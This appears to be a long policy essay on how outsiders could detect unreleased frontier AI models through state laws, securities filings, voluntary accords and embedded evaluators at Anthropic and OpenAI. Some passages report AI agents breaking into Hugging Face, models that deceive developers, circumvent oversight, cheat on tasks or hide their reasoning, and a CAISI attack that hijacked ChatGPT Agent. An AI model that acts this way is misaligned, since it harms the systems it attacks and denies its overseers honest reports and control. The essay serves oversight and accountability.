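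OpenAI's chart has already passed a small test of this sort. Pachocki's value for the model that began solving mathematics problems, about 0.76, matches the 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which supports the guess that OpenAI turned the mathematics model into that product. The match doesn't prove this, because GPT-4o and o1 also have the same loss as each other and are very different models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 percentage points on a test of scientific work. A better base model or better post-training could explain that gain.

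Companies also choose comparisons that suit them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Fable 5.2 leads by 3 points on Anthropic's AECI. Both results can be correct, but Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public can use them.

A developer may want to look ahead of its rivals when it is raising money, hiring or selling. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI also published its figures to stay in the news and to make itself the industry's reference point. Disclosure had a drawback, as Pachocki says, because competitors now know more precisely where OpenAI stands. If developers ever adopt a limit based on loss, the incentive will reverse, because a low number that impresses investors today would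 then oblige the company to stop. Reported figures would then probably improve more slowly just above the limit.

Some claims involve no test that outsiders could rerun. On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one. Its writer still believes some delay took place, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

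## Using what laws and agreements make developers disclose

The law requires developers to disclose information in documents other than a prospectus, but the most detailed duties begin only when a model goes on sale.

Suppose in February 2027 a large developer in San Francisco finishes a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and is far stronger than anything on the market. Thousands of staff, some of them in New York, use it for AI research. Nothing has gone wrong so far, and the company doesn't intend to sell the model or mention it.

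| Regime | Status | What the developer must provide | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety procedures, and a risk summary every three months | Emergency services office | The procedures |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | The same, plus a registration | Financial regulator | The procedures and the developer's name |
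| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | The same, plus a yearly audit | Emergency agency and attorney general | The procedures and a redacted audit report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, but unclear on internal use | A general safety framework | European Commission | Probably little |
| US securities law | Applies when the developer sells shares to the public | Facts that matter to investors | Securities regulator and investors | The whole prospectus |
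| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nothing by law | Auditor and board committee | Nothing by law |
| Federal investigation | Under way | Whatever the investigators demand | Investigators | Usually nothing at first |

### What California would hear

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must publish a transparency report on a new model before or when they deploy it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party". Staff are not third parties, so a model that only the developer's staff use needs no report. Giving outside testers access to the model doesn't count as deployment either.

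Other parts of the law do cover internal use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that sets out its procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" inside the company. But the framework describes procedures rather than particular models, so the company might not need to change it after training a hidden model.

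The duty most likely to bring the model to an official's attention is confidential reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services. The developer must send the office a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of a frontier model. Summaries are due every three months by default, so the office could hear about the hidden model by May 2027. But the developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by writing to the office, without needing its consent. The summary also covers only catastrophic risk, so a developer that judged its model safe could say little about its mathematical ability, even if that ability was exceptional.

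The public can't request the summary under California's records law, and the office must restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know". The office can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but the clause allowing this doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The state's best information about hidden models may therefore stay with a few emergency staff.

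If the hidden model causes a "critical safety incident", the developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most incidents on the law's list require actual harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer, which counts only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no deaths or billion-dollar damage were reported, so on a plain reading, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in this way. A developer could have many internal incidents that outsiders would want to know about without having to report any.

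SB 53 also prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. The developer would break this rule if it announced in April 2027 that none of its models could help make a biological weapon, knowing that its hidden model could. Calling its public product "the most capable model available" probably wouldn't break it, because that is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

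Only the Attorney General can sue for these violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for each. OpenAI plans to spend about that much on computing power every ten minutes in 2026. A large developer probably worries more about a public lawsuit than about the penalty.

### Models below the threshold

Most of these duties would not apply to the hidden model if the developer had trained it with 8 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York and Illinois use the same figure. A company that has trained one model above that threshold remains a "frontier developer", but it must publish transparency reports, summarise internal risks and report incidents only for its frontier models.

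A powerful model could realistically fall outside the law this way, since Anthropic says most of its 2026 releases were below the threshold. Developers may still describe such models voluntarily, as Anthropic does in its system cards, but these laws will cover fewer of a company's models as its training methods improve.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but it can't make the change. It must consider whether people outside the company could verify which models are covered.

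SB 53 also makes an exception where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and the federal government. If the developer were using the hidden model for secret work for a federal agency, a confidentiality clause might override the duty to tell California.

### New York's registry and Illinois's auditors

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers would send the same kind of internal-use summary to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers would need the office's agreement to change the three-month schedule, and the office could share the summaries with other government bodies. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

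The act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Staff in the developer's New York office use the hidden model, so it is probably covered, even if its servers are elsewhere. A developer could try to avoid the law by keeping the model out of that office.

Large developers must also register their names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the office will publish a list of registered companies. They don't have to list their models, but the act lets the office write rules that "consider additional reporting or publication requirements", so it could plausibly ask for such a list without a new law. This power may turn out to be the most useful part of the act for outsiders.

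The act's secrecy rules may also contain a drafting mistake. They exempt internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the public can request the reports, though a court may well decide that legislators cited the wrong section.

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the only one of the three state laws that requires independent audits. California and New York ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that these descriptions are policy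 commitments in the developer's own words.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of its published documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

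The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask to see the report, but the company may redact that version too.

An auditor should have a good chance of discovering the hidden model, because checking that the company has sent its internal-use summaries requires knowing which models it uses internally. But the audit measures compliance with procedures, not capability. A developer that followed its own framework would receive a clean report, and the public might still not learn that the model existed. The model would also have been in use for almost eleven months before the audit requirement began.

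### The European Union

Europe's rules are less clear about internal use. The EU AI Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" before a product reaches the market or is put into service. But the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's "own use". Kwon and Casper explain that staff who use the hidden model for AI research might be doing exempt research or using a regulated system. The EU's authority over the model is weaker if nobody in Europe uses it.

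The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the act. Signatories agree to assess serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the period before release. They must report serious incidents even for models they never release. But they send the European Commission detailed results, in a Model Report, only when they place a model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, the Commission mainly receives the company's safety framework, which the Code calls a "high-level description".

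The company also chooses which risks it considers acceptable. It must reassess a model when the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. A developer that gives the hidden model new tools every week could decide that no single change is large enough to require a reassessment.

California requires developers to publish their disclosures, while the EU mostly has them report directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). European officials may therefore learn about a model before the public does. They can also request more information, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a general-purpose AI developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. The Commission would learn much more from a list of all a developer's internal models than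 it does from a framework, assuming it had authority over those models.

### What a prospectus reveals

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The S-1 contains the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks. Investors can sue over a false statement that matters to them, or over an omission that makes another statement misleading.

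No securities rule requires a developer to list its models. If the developer with the hidden model stayed private, it would have no duty to file a prospectus. If it sold shares to the public, it would have to describe the model to the extent that the company's plans or risks depended on it. Claiming that the public product was its strongest model would be dangerous because the claim would be false. Omitting the hidden model would be safer, but only if the omission didn't make anything else in the prospectus misleading.

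Anthropic's S-1, filed publicly in October 2026, reveals much more about computing power than about models. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company must pay about $450 billion under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years. This includes $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, which Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage". Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because he counts other kinds of deal.

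Even the smaller total averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026. An outsider can be confident that the company expects to need several times more capacity, but can't tell from the contracts how much will go to customers' work and how much to internal research.

The S-1 also puts Anthropic's workforce at about 5,300 at the end of September, so outsiders no longer have to choose between conflicting estimates. It lists about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, enough to pay for two to three years of the company's $450 billion in cloud commitments without any revenue. Anthropic could therefore afford to keep a strong model off the market for quite some time, although its new shareholders might object.

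Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's central business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. The company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This is useful evidence about hidden models because a company with that plan needs its best model for its own research, whether or not it also sells that model. However, it doesn't show how well the plan is working.

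Risk warnings are harder to interpret. The Journal found warnings about cyberattacks and blackmail by uncontrolled models. Lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can imagine, since an investor can't easily complain about a risk the company disclosed. So the blackmail warning doesn't mean that Anthropic has seen its latest model attempt blackmail. But Mowshowitz thinks the document understates the largest dangers, mentioning existential risk only briefly, and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

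A prospectus also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's prospectus covers finances to the end of June, so it leaves out full results for the quarter that had just ended. Mowshowitz expects the company to add them in an amendment, and outsiders can compare successive versions to see what changed.

### The White House Accord and official inquiries

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

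If the developer had signed the agreement and kept to it, its auditor and board committee should learn about the hidden model, though the public wouldn't have to be told. Outsiders could at least ask who the auditor is, which directors sit on the committee, and whether both may examine models that the company doesn't plan to release. A vague answer to the last question would be informative.

A developer that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it might still face legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers. Nobody has yet tested this argument on the accord.

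The FTC can also issue its own binding demands for documents and testimony, and ask a court to enforce them. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. If the FTC asked the developer to describe every model in internal use, the developer would have to disclose the hidden one or challenge the demand. Lying to federal investigators is a crime, so it would be much riskier for the developer than misleading a journalist. The public probably wouldn't find out what the FTC had learned until there was a lawsuit, a settlement or a report.

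Congress is more likely to make its findings public. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A letter from one senator has no legal force, but a committee can issue a subpoena and question executives in a public hearing. When Democrats take control of the Senate in January, Hawley will need their support for a subpoena. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have separate agreements with OpenAI, but these don't cover the other developers.

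### Regulating a model nobody has reported

A regulator normally decides whether a law covers a company, then demands information, checks compliance and punishes violations. Kwon and Casper explain why this order fails for internal models. To decide whether the law applies, the regulator needs to know how much computing power the developer used, what the model can do and whether staff are using it. But the regulator may have no power to demand those facts until it has established that the law applies.

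The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know whom to ask. The bill's main penalty is a ban on deploying models that don't comply, and it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". A company with a hidden model could therefore ignore the law for years and lose nothing unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

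The problem is less severe for known companies such as OpenAI, which California can find without a registry. Officials mainly lack a list of these companies' models, and they could request one without naming any model. A developer could still lie or define "model" narrowly, but if an employee later contradicted a false answer, officials would have a specific false statement to prosecute. The circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe remains for unknown companies with enough chips.

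Even an honest developer can leave officials with outdated information. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then changes it daily through February. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change seemed important enough to report. Officials eventually get a quarterly summary, but it doesn't have to include the test results or a record of the changes. The state laws also don't define "extensively", so a developer could say that hundreds of researchers were still only experimenting with the hidden model.

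Lawmakers could instead impose duties according to the work a model does, for example when staff rely on it to write code or run experiments. That fits the risk well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of the work. Or they could require developers to report a model once its internal use passes a threshold of total computing power. Kwon and Casper think companies would find that rule harder to evade, though it would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. A computing threshold seems the better choice for detecting hidden models, because an auditor could check it against the company's usage records. It would also catch an efficiently trained model if the company used it heavily.

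A federal bill could give auditors more access. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft from June required licensed auditors to visit large developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft also allowed penalties against developers of up to $1 million per violation per day.

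Audits on those terms would probably find the hidden model by August 2027, well before Illinois's first audit. Whether outsiders heard about it would depend on what the auditors had to publish. The draft's requirement to disclose risks publicly applied before release, so it wouldn't have helped with a model the developer never released.

The bill would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to a co-sponsor's office. Outsiders could gain stronger audits but lose the states' separate reporting duties and New York's power to ask for more. In mid-September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Like the whistleblower bills, the bill faces the early January deadline.

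## Sending outside evaluators into the company

Congress hasn't passed a law that sends auditors into AI companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let some in by contract. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Evaluators can see models the developer has never mentioned publicly, but how much the public learns depends largely on the contract.

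### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between how an evaluator can use a model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. These can vary separately, so an evaluator with the source code and two days to read it may learn less than one with a chat window and two months. The table ranks common arrangements by what the evaluator can use and see, and does not account for time.

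| Access | What the evaluator gets | What they can learn about hidden progress | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The model that customers use | Nothing until release | Every unreleased model |
| Pre-release test | A model about to launch, sometimes without safeguards | That model's abilities, shortly before the public | Any better model behind it |
| Document review | A private risk report and answers from staff | Weak points in the company's argument | Models outside the report's scope |
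| Internal model test | The strongest model that staff use | The release gap on particular tests | The pace of progress, unless they return |
| High-access study | Scores over time, training data, interviews | The pace of progress and some of its causes | Anything outside the agreed subject |
| Employee-level access | Internal systems and ordinary contact with staff | Models they didn't know to ask about | Whatever they have no time to read |

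Extra data about public products doesn't help much in detecting undisclosed progress. Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR analyse about 250,000 conversations with Claude, but the conversations showed how people use models already on sale.

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its write-up. The test covered only Sol, not Astra, the stronger model that followed.

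The American and British governments mostly test models at this level too. OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), early access to its next frontier model in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute as voluntary. CAISI tests OpenAI's models for abilities in areas such as hacking and chemical and biological weapons.

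CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its staff used that access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. They found two vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. This was valuable security work, but it provided no information about models further from release.

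In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government advanced models before releasing them to the public. Three days later OpenAI agreed to take part, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The scheme is voluntary and covers models intended for release, so a developer could easily leave out a model it meant to keep in-house.

Document reviews can produce sharper criticism. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR saw an unredacted version and questioned staff. In May 2026 METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. But a review is limited to the scope of the document. In a footnote, METR warned that its review, like the report, did not apply to Mythos.

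METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Microsoft and xAI did not participate. With the same access, an evaluator could run identical tests on each company's internal and public models and measure all four release gaps at once. The results would still arrive late. METR published on 19 May, 64 days after its assessment window closed, and Anthropic had announced Mythos by then.

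### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most informative report so far on hidden progress came from a study that METR began before either company had promised embedded evaluators. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed Anthropic staff and saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, test scores for internal models, and the company's forecasts for future models.

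METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by AECI. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

METR also revealed three recent unreleased models, which it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them between July and October. Anthropic didn't publish Kaplan's charts of its internal models until a month after METR's report.

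Once the internal models are on the chart, the argument that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same no longer holds. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue this. This is probably the best example yet of something that outsiders could not have worked out from public scores.

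Employees who used the strongest internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This number deserves much less weight because it comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR had itself warned in May that people answer such surveys unreliably. Even if the employees are right, progress evidently doesn't increase twelvefold when individual output does.

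Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it would like. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepts this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details were commercially sensitive and could have given other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a serious reason for secrecy, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would also give it.

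METR used the same access to check part of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR has now publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice and kept its access, which is some evidence that it can disagree without losing that access.

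### METR's desks and Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced a broader arrangement, separate from that study. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

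UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. These conversations may be more useful than the laptops for finding hidden progress. Evaluators can request a document only if they already suspect it exists, so casual conversation with the research team may be how they first learn of a model that nobody thought to report to them.

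It isn't clear how much METR can see of model architecture, the design of the networks. Reuters lists it as off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. But CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic may redact, which suggests METR can see at least some of them. Without that information, METR could measure a sudden improvement but might not be able to explain it. It would also find it harder to spot a design that hides more of a model's reasoning, which the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had worried about.

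METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.

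In September, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, became the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Its planned work includes adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage and give them less access and weaker publication rights.

### OpenAI's four assessors

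OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A blank cell in this table means no firm figure is available.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Fee from OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Yes | Two reports, with redactions |
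| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | | No | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | No | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, examined through the models' inner workings | | Yes | Some findings, but mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's team of six will test four claims, which Zvi quotes from the announcement: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons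 of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

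Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that colleagues are using a much stronger model than the ones under assessment. Apollo could not publish this on the engineer's word. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. Readers would know that information was missing, but they might not know that it concerned a stronger model.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has chosen. OpenAI concedes that this scope is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two are still negotiating a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

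None of the four assessments is meant to measure how capable OpenAI's unreleased models are or how fast they are improving, so all four could succeed and still leave the release gap unknown. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the contract forbids Transluce to publish any results about such models.

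### How far OpenAI fell short

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman pledged the same at OpenAI. The critics' strongest evidence comes from Transluce, which says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with colleagues on an approved list.

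Korbak, one of the dismissed safety researchers, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. His former colleague Balesni recalls watching outside auditors haggle with the company over small improvements in access and wondering why they had to after such a public commitment. Zvi adds that no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also noticed that the company linked the programme to the White House Accord and left out Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the passage about the Accord. The Accord is much easier to meet than Altman's promise because it doesn't specify how assessors should work.

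OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, says they are getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models most important for assessing its safety claims. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a longer assessment that includes access to more models.

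The company's concern about security has some basis. METR disclosed in its *Updates* in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target. That risk justifies keeping evaluators' computers on the premises, as OpenAI does. It is a weaker reason to control which employees evaluators can talk to, since those employees already know the information and take it with them when they leave work.

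OpenAI hasn't kept the September pledge, as its critics say. Anthropic has come much closer, though so far only with METR. OpenAI's pilots may still turn into something better, and Zvi, despite his complaints, welcomes the work and thinks the company picked credible partners.

### Who controls publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October, a week before it announced METR's terms.

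Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said it didn't describe all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring systems between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

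Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having company staff watch embedded teams at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Those rules might prevent leaks, but a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a training method that doubles the pace of progress would be very valuable to competitors, and the public would especially want to know about it.

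Even a contract that gives the company no veto leaves evaluators with a reason to be polite, because the company can decline to invite them back. METR and Redwood admitted that the risk of deterring developers from calling in evaluators influenced how they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack, though they stood by their findings. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. These measures would not oblige a developer to renew an evaluator's contract.

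### Fees, other business and small teams

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, a condition Accenture clearly does not meet. Even if its staff are honest, a damaging report could cost their employer far more than the evaluation fee.

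METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though developers give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need developers' money, but it can't study their internal models without their cooperation.

Goodfire's position is the most awkward of OpenAI's four because OpenAI pays it and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that it values its independence. The work could make OpenAI's models safer without outsiders learning much from it.

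Team size is a problem even for the best-placed evaluator. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell notes that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of procedure. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, or nearly 900 for each METR evaluator. Six people can establish that a hidden model exists by finding one document, but they would have great difficulty ruling out others.

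### Terms to check before relying on a report

Most evaluators now publish at least some of their terms, and a reader should look at these before the findings.

1. Which models did the evaluator examine, and up to what date? The best answer includes every model in internal use on the last day of the assessment.
2. Who chose the questions? In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described outside assessments as a way to confirm its safety claims or add evidence for them. An evaluator limited to the company's claims may never reach the problem that the company overlooked.
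3. Could employees speak in private? METR's own proposals, published the day before Anthropic announced its access, call for private interviews. A manager in the room, or a list of approved names, makes silence from staff much less reassuring.
4. Can the evaluator disclose refusals? Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.
5. What can the company redact, and can the evaluator say when a redaction matters? "No important evidence is missing" is a much stronger statement from an evaluator who was free to write the opposite.
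6. How long can the company delay publication? A finding about the strongest internal model may be several models out of date after six months.
7. Who pays, and what other business do they have together? Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds a related question, whether the company approved the individual members of the team. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff, for example, and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest.
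8. Who receives the unredacted version? Transluce's will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take concerns to the committee directly if the company's executives don't resolve them.

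## Tracing how news of a capability reaches the board

Directors usually learn about a model from managers, who heard about it from researchers, and a finding can get lost or change along the way. Transluce is an exception because it can take its concerns straight to a committee of directors at OpenAI.

### From a test result to the boardroom

Suppose an engineer finds that an unreleased model can break into a simulated company network in 3 out of 10 attempts. She tells the model's research lead, who tells the internal safety group (at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group). The group tells the chief executive, who briefs the board's safety committee, and the committee's chair reports to the full board. If people passed on four out of five serious findings at each of these five steps, only about a third would reach the full board.

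The engineer first has to pick this result out of hundreds. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that all current frontier models sometimes cheat on their tasks. A researcher who often sees cheating may treat a new kind as a bug to fix, and not mention it to anyone senior.

The safety group then compares the finding with the thresholds in company policy, and a result below the threshold may not be reported further. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), experts suggested that the models behind the attack might have reached a level at which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that it would consider the incident under that policy, with the Safety Advisory Group and the directors' committee, after its investigation.

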